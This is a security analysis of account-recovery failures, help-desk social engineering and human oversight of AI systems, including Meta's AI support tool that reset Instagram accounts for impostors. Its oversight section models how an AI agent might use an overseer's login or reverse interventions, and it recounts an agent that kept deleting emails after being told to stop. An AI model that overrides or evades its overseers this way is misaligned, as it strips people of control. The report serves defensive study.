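| Frequent-flyer number | 9% | 4.2% in one guess | about 2 |

The frequent-flyer number is the least useful of these questions, although it looks like the safest. It rejects 91% of owners, and an owner is only about twice as likely to answer correctly as a stranger with one guess. If the stranger had more guesses, the ratio would be lower.

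The two aims conflict because people remember ordinary facts about their lives, which are widely shared or easy to look up. They forget unusual facts, such as a library card number (22% recall), because they seldom use them. Some questions still do better than others on both measures in the table, as city of birth does compared with father's middle name. But city of birth would be a poor choice for Korean speakers, so no single question suits everyone.

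Asking two questions improves the ratio of owners to impostors admitted, but it also turns away many more owners. Multiplying the success rates for each question predicts the combined figures almost exactly. For impostors, 6.9% × 14.6% is about 1%, and for owners, 79% × 74% is about 58%. If 10,000 owners and 100 impostors made claims, asking for the city of birth alone would admit about seven impostors and turn away about 2,100 owners. Asking for both answers would admit one impostor and turn away about 4,100 owners.

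These percentages don't measure how often anyone broke into Google accounts. Google never asked more than one question, and a correct answer was not enough to recover an account. But the figures understate the danger in one respect, because a real impostor may research a particular person. In their slides, Bonneau and colleagues recall that in 2008 someone got into the Yahoo account of the US politician Sarah Palin by answering questions about her date of birth and where she met her husband, which are easier to look up in a biography than to guess from a list of popular answers.

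### Codes, and who else they depend on

Google's researchers recommended sending a code to the owner's phone or backup email address instead of asking security questions. The owner has nothing to remember, and recovery succeeded 81% of the time by text message and 75% by email, compared with 61% for security questions among English-speaking US users. Codes are also hard to guess, since an attacker who gets ten tries at a random six-digit number has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success.

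An impostor doesn't have to guess a recovery code if he can receive it, and a SIM swap gives him every code texted to the owner's number. A service that texts recovery codes therefore relies on the phone carrier's staff for part of its identity check. If it emails them instead, it relies on how the mailbox itself is recovered, which may also depend on the phone. Neither the account owner nor an employer who has issued him a strong key can see these dependencies from the sign-in page.

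More recent figures from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, are harder to interpret. Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) credits AI with helping to raise the success rate for recovering hacked accounts in the US and Canada by a relative 30% or more that year. The company gave no starting point, so the rate could have risen from 20% to 26% or from 70% to 91%. It also did not report how many successful claimants were impostors, so the rise could reflect better recognition of owners or less strict checks on everybody. Meta attributed the gain to better recognition of people's usual devices and locations, clearer guidance, simpler verification and an optional selfie video. It also said that new account hacks had fallen by more than 30% worldwide over the past year.

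### Instagram's recovery failure in 2026

On 19 March 2026 Meta began a wider rollout of an AI support assistant that could act on requests as well as answer questions. According to Meta (2026), the assistant could reset passwords and would typically reply within five seconds. Meta had also started offering it, in selected cases, to people in the US and Canada who were locked out of Facebook and Instagram.

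Four weeks later, impostors were using an AI-assisted recovery system to take over Instagram accounts. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) date the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May. *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026) cites Telegram messages suggesting that the flaw was already several months old.

The impostors supplied an email address that had never belonged to the account, and the system sent that address the means to reset the password. A reset link is good evidence of ownership only if it goes to an address the owner registered earlier, because using it then requires access to the owner's mail. According to Krebs on Security (2026), a video released by the hackers also showed the connection appearing to come from near the owner's home, so a check for unfamiliar locations would not have flagged it.

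The abuse became public at the end of May. Krebs on Security reported that intruders had posted pro-Iranian images on the Instagram accounts of the Obama White House and of the US Space Force's chief master sergeant. Others took short account names, which they claimed were worth more than half a million dollars. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* also named the cosmetics chain Sephora as a victim. People who had lost their accounts complained that they could not reach a human to override the wrong decision.

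Meta later wrote that it disabled the tool and cancelled all outstanding reset links the day it identified the abuse. But The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* mentions reports of attacks after Meta announced a fix, and *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) says the abuse ended in the first week of June. Some of the late reports may have come from owners who had only just noticed an earlier attack.

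Whittaker writes that Meta notified at least 20,225 people, the total in the Maine listing. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, gives 37 users as an upper bound for that state, because some account owners may have requested the resets themselves. If Meta counted the same way everywhere, the number of stolen accounts could be somewhat below 20,225. The Maine listing says Meta notified consumers on 19 June, nine weeks after the breach began, although Instagram had reportedly started sending password-reset notifications to affected users earlier that month.

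### Was the chatbot deceived?

Early press accounts, including one by Krebs on Security, said that hackers had tricked the bot. Krebs quoted Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, who said that the bot, like human support staff, was eager to help and open to persuasion. Meta instead told the attorneys general that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended", but that a bug in a separate code path meant the system did not check whether the address supplied matched the one on the account.

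In both versions, a requester supplies a new address and the system sends a reset link there. The versions differ on which component should have blocked the request. If Meta is right, deception played little part, because the software would have sent a link to any address it received, whether or not the requester's story was convincing. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, thought the published exchange barely counted as an attack on the language model. He blamed Meta for connecting a chatbot to a support system that could complete a whole account recovery.

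Meta had an interest in describing the fault narrowly, and outsiders cannot inspect the code. Its explanation does fit the repair it planned to make before relaunching the tool, which was to have the system compare the address with the account's existing details before starting any reset. Whether the tool "worked" still depends on whether it includes the code behind the chatbot. Meta had put into service a system that gave strangers other people's accounts, and it makes little difference to the owners which part should have made the comparison.

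The case is therefore poor evidence that chatbots are easier to fool than clerks. A human clerk who used the same software, and trusted it to compare the addresses, would have sent the same links. Meta replaced the clerk without adding the missing check. Tracfone and US Mobile had a similar gap in 2019, when their software moved phone numbers for callers staff had not authenticated.

Automation changed how the failure spread. A caller to US Mobile had to reach a lax worker, whereas Instagram's system presumably made the same mistake for everyone who asked. The total averages about 460 accounts a day over the 44 days, though the abuse may have peaked at the end, when instructions were circulating on Telegram. But Meta could close the gap everywhere by switching off one tool, which a company with thousands of telephone staff cannot do.

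Two-factor authentication limited the damage. The reset gave the impostor a new password but did not change the second factor, so he still could not sign in to an account that required one. According to Meta's letter and the hackers themselves, the method did not get round two-factor authentication, although Tangermann's article implies that it did. A recovery route that restores only one factor is much less dangerous than one that restores everything. The drawback is that an owner who loses both factors together has to prove his identity twice.

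### What NIST requires for recovery

NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, issued the current version of its sign-in rules, SP 800-63B-4, in July 2025. It writes them for US government services, and private companies may adopt them. NIST recognises four general methods of recovery:

- **Saved recovery codes.** The owner receives a random code of at least 64 bits, usually at enrolment, and keeps it offline, for example on paper. The service stores only a scrambled (hashed) form of it, and replaces it after one use.
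- **Issued recovery codes.** The service sends a random code of at least six digits to an address already on the account. The code lasts at most 10 minutes by text or voice call, 24 hours by email, and 21 days by post within the contiguous United States (30 days elsewhere).
- **Recovery contacts.** The code goes to a trusted associate whom the owner named in advance, with up to 24 hours more for that person to pass it on. The service should remind the owner every year to review the list.
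- **Repeated identity proofing.** The owner goes through some of the original identity check again, such as showing documents, and the service confirms that the result matches the existing account.

NIST does not accept personal knowledge questions as a recovery method. It also requires services to limit attempts to enter a code, because an attacker with unlimited attempts would eventually guess even six random digits.

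When the owner adds a recovery address that the service did not verify during identity proofing, the service must send a confirmation code there and wait for the owner to enter it. This rule alone would not have protected Instagram's users, since an impostor can easily confirm his own address. It is useful only if the service has already established that the person adding the address owns the account.

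The proof an owner must give to recover an account depends on how strongly they can normally sign in. NIST defines three levels of authentication. Level 1 requires only one factor, level 2 requires two, and level 3 also requires a cryptographic key that software cannot copy out of its hardware.

| Strongest sign-in on the account | What recovery requires |
|---|---|
| Level 1 | One saved code, issued code or code from a recovery contact |
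| Level 2 | Two codes obtained by different methods, or one code plus a remaining factor, or repeated identity proofing |
| Level 3, after identity proofing at either of the two lower grades | The same as level 2 |
| Level 3, after proofing at the highest grade | A match with the biometric sample taken at an attended, on-site session |

The two codes must come by different methods, and a text message and an email count as one method because both deliver issued codes. This rule helps against a thief who holds an unlocked phone and can read both. The third row shows the limit written into a standard. An owner may sign in every day with a hardware key that nobody can copy, but someone who finds his printed code in a drawer and can read his email can get into the account without the key. Only the highest grade of proofing closes this gap, and it requires the owner to have appeared in person and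 given a biometric sample beforehand.

To avoid the need for recovery, NIST tells services to encourage account owners to keep at least two separate means of signing in. If the wholesaler's duty manager loses his key but has another in the office safe, he can sign in with that and register a replacement, which NIST does not count as recovery. He avoids the wait, but an impostor can still try the recovery route. When few genuine employees need that route, the company can make it stricter without locking many of them out.

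Every recovery must also trigger a notice to the owner. Services must support at least two notification addresses per account and send the notice to all of them except postal ones. For recovery at level 3, they must also send a letter. They must send one too when the only non-postal address on file is the one that received the recovery code, because an impostor who intercepted the code would also intercept the warning. The notice must explain what to do if the owner did not request the recovery. An Instagram user who had lost their account would have needed both those instructions and someone to act on their report.

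Besides the four methods, the guidelines let a service use its own recovery method, and NIST gives the example of contacting one of the service's agents. The service must base its choice on a risk analysis and document it, but NIST's recovery rules do not specify what the agent must ask. A company can therefore adopt the code lengths, expiry times and notices above and still leave the hardest cases to whichever agent answers the phone.

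## How help desks were persuaded to reset access

Inside a company, the agent who answers that phone usually works on the IT help desk, which employees call when they forget a password, replace a phone or cannot connect to the network. In many companies, the agent can set a new password, cancel the old second factor and register a new one. The agent may have no authority over payments or AI systems, but can give a caller access to the account of someone who does. If the food wholesaler's duty manager releases held payments from his staff account, anyone who gets the help desk to reset that account can release them too.

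Instagram's faulty recovery tool did not change the second factor. But if a single help-desk worker can replace both the password and the second factor, an attacker who persuades that worker can get past two-factor protection in one conversation.

### Speed, courtesy and verification

Companies set up help desks to get people back to work. Managers can easily measure waiting times, call lengths and caller satisfaction, but not how many impostors the desk turned away, because an impostor who gives up looks much like an employee who has remembered his password. If managers judge workers on what they can easily measure, a worker does better by skipping an identity check than by insisting on it, since the check lengthens the call and annoys the caller, who is nearly always genuine and may be senior to the worker.

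Experience also discourages the worker from checking callers. If one reset request in 10,000 came from an impostor and a worker handled 2,000 requests a year (both figures are invented), she would meet an impostor about once every five years. If she never checked anyone, she would still make the right decision 9,999 times out of 10,000, and callers would thank her.

The calculation is different for the company. Suppose its desk handles 50,000 resets a year, a check adds two minutes to each, and the workers' time costs $30 an hour. The extra time would cost $50,000 a year. If the check also wrongly turned away 5% of genuine employees, who each lost four hours of work at $50 an hour, that would add $500,000. The check would still pay for itself if it prevented one $380 million loss, the amount at stake in the Clorox case below, every 690 years. Most of the cost comes from false refusals, so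 a company that wants to keep its check should make it easy for genuine employees to pass.

Outsourcing splits these costs between two companies. The contractor pays for the extra minutes, while the client bears the loss from a breach unless their contract or a court shifts it to the contractor, as Clorox is asking a court to do.

### The calls to Clorox's service desk

Cognizant, an IT services company, had run the service desk at Clorox, a US maker of bleach and other household products, for about ten years before the attack. Clorox sued Cognizant in a California state court on 22 July 2025, according to Today's General Counsel's *Clorox Sues Cognizant After Hack Exposes Lapses in Identity Verification* (2025). The account of the calls below is Clorox's, as reported in The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack*.

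Clorox says it had told the desk never to reset anyone's credentials without verifying the person first. From January 2023, the desk's workers were supposed to use MyID, a company tool for verifying employees and letting them reset their own passwords. If MyID was unavailable, they were to ask for the caller's username and manager's name.

On 11 August 2023, Clorox alleges, an impostor posing as a person the complaint names only as Employee 1 obtained these changes without any check:

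- In the first call, the worker reset the password for Okta, a service that manages staff sign-ins, and the password for the company's virtual private network (VPN), the encrypted connection that staff use from outside. When the caller reported trouble with Microsoft's second factor, the worker reset that as well.
- In a second call, the desk reset the same second factor again.
- In a third call, it reset the Okta credentials again.
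- The desk also changed the phone number that received Employee 1's codes by text message.

The impostor then used the account to study Clorox's network and picked out a second employee, who worked in IT security. In two more calls, the impostor got the desk to reset that employee's second factors. The employee's account had privileged access, which allows actions on the network that ordinary staff can't take.

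If Clorox's version is right, the help desk's software made every change without enforcing the verification rule, as happened at Tracfone and US Mobile in 2019. The desk also seems to have treated a security team member's account like any other, although an impostor could do far more with it. NIST's rules make recovery harder for accounts with stronger normal sign-in, and a company could also make it harder for accounts that can do more.

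Help desks should also have treated the repeated requests as evidence. Some employees lose a password and a second factor on the same day, for example when someone steals their bag, but far fewer need the same factor reset twice within hours and then a new phone number. A worker who sees only the current call can't notice this pattern, but could if the software showed earlier resets.

Even if workers had followed the procedure, an impostor who had done some research could have passed the fallback check. Managers' names often appear on professional networking sites, and many companies build usernames from employees' names. MyID would therefore have protected Clorox only if workers could not switch to the fallback whenever a caller had trouble with the tool.

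Clorox also alleges that the desk never sent the emails that should have told Employee 1 and their manager about the resets. The manager's email would probably have been more useful, because by then the impostor may have been able to open Employee 1's mailbox but not the manager's.

### What Clorox lost, and Cognizant's reply

Clorox detected the intruder within three hours, according to Computer Weekly's *Scattered Spider victim Clorox sues helpdesk provider*. It still had to take systems offline, pause manufacturing and process orders by hand. Clorox says the attack cost it $380 million, including $49 million for repairs, and that it lost most of the rest because it could not ship products to shops. Its sales volume was 6% lower over the next six months.

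Clorox is claiming the $380 million from Cognizant, and no court has assessed the figure. The Record notes that Clorox had recovered $100 million from insurers. The claim covers more than the resets, since Clorox also blames Cognizant for mistakes during the clean-up, such as failing to deactivate certain accounts (Insurance Journal, 2025).

Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for "a narrow scope of help desk services", that it had performed these reasonably, and that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity. It called Clorox's own defences inept. The reply mostly concerns who was responsible for security and does not settle what the workers asked on the calls. Both companies could be partly right, since the desk may have skipped its checks and Clorox's network may have made it too easy to get from an ordinary account to a privileged one.

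The public evidence about the calls consists of three partial transcripts that Clorox chose to include in a heavily redacted complaint. Maxie Reynolds, a social-engineering specialist who is not involved in the case, told Insurance Journal that a fair evaluation would need the full transcripts. She added that if the caller really only had to ask, she would call it negligence, not social engineering. The distinction affects the remedy, because training workers to recognise deception does little for a desk that resets access for anyone who asks.

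Clorox sued Cognizant for breach of contract, breach of the duty of good faith and fair dealing, gross negligence and intentional misrepresentation, according to TechRadar's *Clorox sues Cognizant for "giving away" passwords which led to major breach*. Atkins (2026) reported on 25 March, in *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*, that a judge had dismissed the misrepresentation claim but let most of the suit continue. In that claim, Clorox had argued that Cognizant misled it into believing the desk's staff were trained in its procedures. The ruling allows Clorox to try to prove its remaining claims, but it doesn't establish that the calls went as Clorox describes.

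### An impostor with the right details at Marks and Spencer

Requiring an answer to an identity question helps only if impostors don't know the answer. The British retailer Marks and Spencer (M&S) lost control of part of its systems after attackers got in on 17 April 2025. Its chairman, Archie Norman, described the breach to members of Parliament that July, in the House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). He said the attackers used "sophisticated impersonation", appearing as a particular person and having that person's details rather than simply asking for a new password.

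Norman also said that the point of entry partly involved a third party. He did not name it or describe its work, so we cannot conclude from his evidence that an outside help desk reset a password, although the case resembles Clorox in other ways. If a worker did check the details, M&S had the same problem as the phone carriers whose questions an outsider could answer.

Norman also told the committee that 50,000 people work on the company's systems, including shop staff and contractors, and that an attacker needs to be lucky with only one of them. If, for illustration, each person independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving way to an impostor, the chance that at least one would is over 99%. An attacker couldn't ring them all without somebody raising the alarm, but he can choose whom to ring. If only 50 people could grant what he wanted, the chance would fall to 0.5%. A company can't train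 50,000 people never to be fooled, but it can often reduce the number who can reset an account or grant an override.

M&S discovered the intrusion on 19 April, two days after it began, and shut down many of its own systems to contain it. Norman estimated the lost profit at £300 million before insurance, and said each week without online sales had cost about £10 million. Clorox found its intruder within three hours and still claims a loss of similar size, though the two companies measured different things. In both cases the intruder had moved beyond the first account before anyone noticed, and the company then had to switch off systems that may have been working properly. An override that grants access can therefore be much harder to undo than one that releases a single payment, even if the company learns of the mistake within hours.

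### Callers who posed as the help desk

An impostor can get around a help desk that follows every rule by phoning employees and pretending to be the desk. In July 2020, callers claimed to work in the IT department of Twitter, now X, and four employees gave them their login details, according to *Superintendent Linda Lacewell Announces Release of New York State Department of Financial* (Cooley, 2020), which summarises the findings of New York's financial regulator.

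The callers had a believable reason to call. SC Media's *Twitter hackers lured employees to give up VPN credentials* reports the regulator's finding that they offered help with the VPN, which all of Twitter's employees were using and regularly had trouble with. They had also apparently looked up employees' job titles and duties. Someone struggling with a bad connection is likely to welcome a call from IT, and a caller who knows the company sounds official.

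Twitter required a second factor, but this did not stop the hackers. Employees typed their login details into an imitation of the company's sign-in page, and the hackers entered those details on the real one. The employees then received a request to confirm the sign-in, and some approved it. Their approval was evidence that they were present and wanted to sign in, but it did not show who was signing in on the real page. A phishing-resistant credential would not have worked on the imitation page.

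Twitter's *An update on our security incident* (2020) describes two rounds of deception. The hackers first deceived employees by phone, some of whom had no access to the tools for managing users' accounts. They used these employees' logins to read about Twitter's internal processes, and learned enough to approach colleagues who did have access. They then targeted 130 accounts and posted from 45 of them. The victims included Barack Obama, Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk, and the posts, which promised to double any bitcoin that readers sent, brought in over $118,000.

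The worker had no special powers but was thus valuable for knowing who did. In an organisation that oversees AI systems, a list of the people who can grant overrides, with the usual form of their requests, would be just as useful to an impostor. The hackers also did not have to persuade a support worker to reset Obama's account, because they could use the support tools themselves.

Twitter wrote that it strictly limited access to those tools and regularly audited permissions, but the regulator found its access controls inadequate and noted that the company had no chief information security officer. After the attack, Twitter restricted access much further and warned users that it would answer support requests more slowly, so people with genuine problems also faced delays.

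Companies routinely make employees prove their identity to the help desk, but employees may have no way to check that they are dealing with the real help desk. Some help desks make this worse by asking callers to read out a code, which teaches staff that it is normal to give codes over the phone to someone who claims to be from IT. Employees need a way to verify the help desk before they follow its instructions, such as calling back on a number they already have.

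### Familiar faces and voices as evidence

Strangers can now copy a person's face and voice, so a video call could fool the wholesaler's desk even if the caller looked and sounded like the duty manager. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, relied on faces and voices as evidence and sent criminals about HK$200 million ($25 million). Arup later confirmed that it was the victim, as Fortune (2025) reports.

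The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2024, describes what the police believed had happened. The employee received an email that appeared to come from the chief financial officer at the UK head office, inviting him to a group video call about confidential transactions. The fraudsters had prerecorded the call using deepfake software (AI that produces realistic false images and voices) and public recordings of the officer. After the instructions had played, they ended the call on a pretext and continued by instant message. RTHK (2024) reported police statements that the employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts.

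China Daily (2024) reports that he was suspicious at first, but that his doubts faded when he saw the finance chief and several colleagues on the screen. One group of fraudsters had produced all the images, so the colleagues' images added almost no evidence beyond the finance chief's, even though seeing several familiar people feels like independent confirmation.

A caller who looks real on video may provide only weak evidence that he is genuine. The World Economic Forum's *Why detecting dangerous AI is key to keeping trust alive* (2025) puts people's accuracy at identifying deepfakes at 55–60%. Accuracy must vary with the quality of the fake, but this range allows a rough calculation. If a viewer is right 60% of the time about both real and fake videos, judging that a caller looks real multiplies the odds that he is genuine by 60 ÷ 40, or 1.5. At 55%, the multiplier is about 1.2. By comparison,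 a correct PIN multiplied the odds by 80 in the earlier phone carrier example, which used invented figures.

The Hong Kong police advise people to ask a video caller to turn their head, to test the caller with questions, and to confirm any request for money by telephone. Because the fraudsters had prerecorded the Arup call, the employee could have exposed it by asking any question that required an answer. Software that responds live would defeat that test, and watching for odd movements will stop working as the software improves. A telephone call to a number the employee already had would not depend on the quality of the fake.

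The employee also relied on the video call as an identity check for everything that came after it. The payment instructions continued on a messaging service, where the employee could not see the sender, and the call was no evidence of who typed those messages.

Hong Kong police received only three deepfake fraud cases between the start of 2023 and the end of May 2024. In one of them, another fake finance chief cost a trading company nearly HK$4 million. The published accounts of the Clorox, M&S and Twitter breaches do not mention a cloned voice. A cloned voice might add little on a large help desk, because the worker has never heard the real employee speak. It is more dangerous where people know each other. Staff on the wholesaler's desk talk to the same duty manager every week, so they have good reason to trust his voice and would be easier to fool with a copy of it.

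### The four cases, stage by stage

The table sets the cases against the five stages of a request. The Clorox column contains that company's allegations.

| Stage | Clorox, 2023 | M&S, 2025 | Twitter, 2020 | Arup, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | An employee locked out of an account | A real individual | The company's IT department | The finance chief at head office |
| Authentication | Desk asked for no proof | Impostor had the person's details; checks not disclosed | Staff accepted the callers as IT, then confirmed the sign-in | Employee recognised faces and voices |
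| Judgement | Repeated resets on one day raised no objection | Not disclosed | Hackers used the support tools themselves | Employee accepted a confidential request |
| Execution | New passwords, second factors and phone number | Access to internal systems | Posts from 45 accounts | 15 transfers to five bank accounts |
| Notice | No alert emails; intruder found within three hours | Intruder found after two days | Twitter noticed the same day | Delay not disclosed |

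No single check would have stopped all four incidents. Software that refused to reset an unverified caller's password would have helped Clorox, if its allegations are true. It would have made no difference at Arup, where the criminals compromised no systems, according to the World Economic Forum's *This engineering firm was hit by a deepfake fraud*. Better questions at the help desk would not have protected Twitter, because its employees never rang the desk. An organisation that copies the fix from the latest well-known breach may remain vulnerable to impostors who use a different method.

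Judgement seems to have helped little in any of these cases. The Arup employee doubted the request but settled his doubts by looking at who was asking, treating evidence of identity as evidence of authorisation. Even a fully authenticated finance chief should have had to explain why a confidential deal required 15 transfers to five local accounts.

### What breach reports leave out

These cases became public because the impostors succeeded, and companies don't publicize calls that fail the identity check. Four successes could come from 40 attempts, an impostor acceptance rate of 10%, or from 40,000, a rate of 0.01%. A company would respond very differently to those two rates, but it can't tell from breach reports which is closer to the truth. The Princeton researchers' fifty calls to phone carriers are better evidence of how often impostors succeed because the researchers also recorded the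 calls that failed.

Even among successful attacks, the public hears mainly about the largest. Clorox and M&S could hardly have kept quiet when products were missing from shelves or customers could not order online. Norman told Parliament he had reason to believe that two major cyberattacks on large British companies had gone unreported in the previous four months. A company has even less reason to disclose an attack if it loses little and its customers notice nothing. Losses of $380 million or £300 million show how bad a mistaken reset can be, but they are probably much larger than the usual loss.

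Companies also have a stake in how they describe these attacks. Clorox, which wants a court to hold its contractor liable, stresses that the impostor used no elaborate ploy, which makes the worker who gave way look careless. Norman was answering press suggestions that M&S had left a back door open when he stressed how sophisticated the impersonation was, which makes the company look unlucky. The callers may really have differed that much. Some facts are also missing for good reasons, since M&S would not discuss its dealings with the attackers during a live police investigation, and Twitter held back details of its repairs to protect those repairs.

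The cases also can't show whether people are the weakest part of a system, because they all involve deception. They include no attackers who broke in through a software flaw, and no companies whose careful staff forced attackers to try one. They show that an impostor can get through or around a help desk and do enormous damage, but not that this is the most likely way in.

A company can learn more from its own ordinary calls. Clorox says recordings captured the resets in its case. A help desk that records its calls can draw a random sample and count how many resets workers made without the required check, even if every caller was genuine. Suppose workers skipped the check in 30 of 1,000 sampled calls. An impostor who reached a worker at random would then have at least a 3% chance of avoiding the check, and about a 9% chance over three independent calls. The company would also need a test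 with simulated impostors to learn how many could pass the check when workers did apply it.

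## How a genuine overseer can be misled, overloaded or bribed

Even with a perfect identity check, the real worker on the food wholesaler's operations desk can release a payment to a thief. The worker may be misled by a forged invoice that the AI agent passed on, overloaded by the sixtieth prompt of the shift, or bribed.

### A threat model of oversight

Ditz and colleagues treat human oversight as if it were a software application and ask where an attacker could interfere with it. This method, which security specialists call threat modelling, involves drawing the system, listing what needs protection, working out what could go wrong and choosing countermeasures. Ditz and colleagues count anything that makes oversight ineffective as an attack, even if the attacker never gains access to a system.

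The diagram puts the overseers at the centre of the data flows. Users send inputs to the AI system, receive its outputs, and can report problems directly to the overseers. The AI system sends the overseers data about its operation, and they send back interventions such as corrections or a shutdown command. Separate oversight software analyses the data and helps the overseers make decisions. Management gives them instructions and receives their reports, and an external advisory board supplies guidelines. False information from any of these five sources could lead an overseer to make a wrong decision, even if the overseer's login is secure.

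One party has more rights than another at five privilege boundaries: between users and the AI system, users and overseers, the AI system and overseers, overseers and management, and overseers and the advisory board. An attacker has three entry points, which are the users' login, the overseers' login, and managers' access to the oversight system. Managers' access includes their authority within the organisation, so a manager's instruction can be an entry point.

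The researchers then go through STRIDE, a checklist of six classes of threat that takes its name from their initials.

| Threat | Meaning | Example in AI oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Acting under a false identity | An intruder, or the AI agent itself, uses an overseer's login |
| Tampering | Altering data or a system's behaviour | Poisoned training data makes the AI system behave in ways overseers don't expect |
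| Repudiation | Doing something forbidden without leaving a reliable record | A bribed overseer alters the logs |
| Information disclosure | Reading data without permission | An outsider intercepts the data that overseers work from |
| Denial of service | Keeping legitimate users out | Overseers can't reach the AI system to stop it |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining more rights than one should have | The AI system gains enough rights to reverse the overseers' interventions |

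The checklist was made for software and does not fit people well. It lists bribery under repudiation because a bribed overseer may be able to hide the evidence, but he can do just as much damage with the logs intact. It covers social engineering mainly as a way to steal an overseer's login, so it barely covers an overseer who has signed in properly but believes something false.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

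The model deals with such cases better through its list of what needs protection. Ditz and colleagues take four conditions for effective oversight from a 2024 paper by Sarah Sterz and others, and treat each as something an attacker could damage:

- Epistemic access means that overseers know enough about the system and about the consequences of intervening. It fails if the wholesaler's worker sees a supplier's name on a payment but not that the agent changed the supplier's bank details an hour earlier.
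- Causal power means that their interventions work. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to.
- Self-control means that overseers direct their own actions. Fatigue, intoxication and threats all undermine it. So does a stolen login, because somebody else then acts in the overseer's name.
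- Fitting intentions means that overseers want to do the job properly. A bribe can remove this motive at once, and poor working conditions can wear it down slowly.

Identity checks protect against the stolen login but do little about the other problems on the list. An organisation also needs all four conditions at once. Ditz and colleagues give the example of an eye clinic where an attack on the network might leave the retinal scanner able to examine emergency patients, but the doctors could no longer oversee its results effectively, however alert and honest they were.

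Because the analysis is theoretical, it does not rank the threats by likelihood or harm, so a company can't use it to decide whether to spend money on preventing bribery or on better prompts. Ditz and colleagues call their list of risks a starting point and advise organisations to estimate how easy each attack would be and how much harm it could do. Their six countermeasures are also general: intrusion detection, encryption, network management, transparency, staff training, and red teaming, in which a team simulates attackers. The first three would do little about an overseer who is properly signed in but mistaken. We need experiments on people who review a machine's work to find out how often overseers make such mistakes.

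### Excessive trust in a machine's advice

Automation bias can make people miss a problem that a system fails to flag, or follow its incorrect advice. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the size of the effect seems to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. Many of the recent experiments come from medicine, where researchers can compare a doctor's answer with a known diagnosis.

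*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies et al., 2026) tested 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each answered 16 questions unaided, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

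An overseer matters most when the AI system is wrong. In 48 cases, a physician started with the right answer and the AI system gave a wrong one. Physicians gave up the right answer in 17 of these cases. They did so in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one source supported the wrong advice, but in only 2 of the 25 where they thought none did.

The researchers did not assign convincing sources at random. A physician who was already unsure may have been more likely both to see support in a source and to change the answer, so the sources may not have caused the whole difference. The result is still uncomfortable, because a careful reviewer ought to check the sources, and the AI system had chosen them itself. Phone carriers had a related problem when they accepted proof that the caller could have created.

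In a 2025 randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. Half of them received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. This group scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others, and the difference was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the scores average all six cases and the errors affected only the three flawed ones, this group's performance on those three was about 28 points lower. About 70% of participants used the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

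An older mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, found a larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers.

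Other studies report much smaller figures. In a randomised trial by the developers of a lung pathology system, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), accuracy fell after AI advice in only 32 of 5,264 observations (0.6%) and improved in 477. In another pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), participants dropped a correct judgement after wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%). Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

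Part of the gap comes from the use of different denominators. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians gave up a right answer after receiving wrong advice 17 times. That was 2.3% of all 736 decisions, but 35% of the 48 cases in which a physician who was initially right received wrong advice. A hospital estimating the harm to expect from a usually accurate system needs the lower figure, but the higher figure is a better guide if someone can make the system give wrong advice at a moment they choose.

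People can also trust a machine too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public. In both groups, participants rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice, which they did in no more than 9% of cases. Rejecting correct advice would be the worse error if an AI monitor correctly recommended an emergency stop.

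The choice of participants matters too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks that matched their work, whereas five of the nine recruited online workers with little knowledge of the task or stake in it. Experiments on online workers may therefore exaggerate how prone professional overseers are to automation bias. But Chanda and colleagues' participants were professionals answering questions in their own field, so expertise doesn't remove the problem.

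### Prompts that people approve without judging

An overseer of an AI agent usually has to decide whether to allow an action, rather than choose a diagnosis. Yan asked 113 people in the US, none with a professional software background, to supervise a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and errands. The agent attempted 18 actions, 11 of which were necessary for the tasks the participant had set. The other seven went beyond those tasks, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

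One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a language model let eight actions through and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. Participants in the third group decided in advance whether each of four kinds of action would be allowed, referred to them, or forbidden.

| Design | Participants | Average prompts | Overreaching actions approved when prompted | Overreaching actions blocked |
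|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18.0 | 40% | 60% |
| Model refers some actions | 44 | 10.0 | 46% | 54% |
| Rules set in advance | 35 | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

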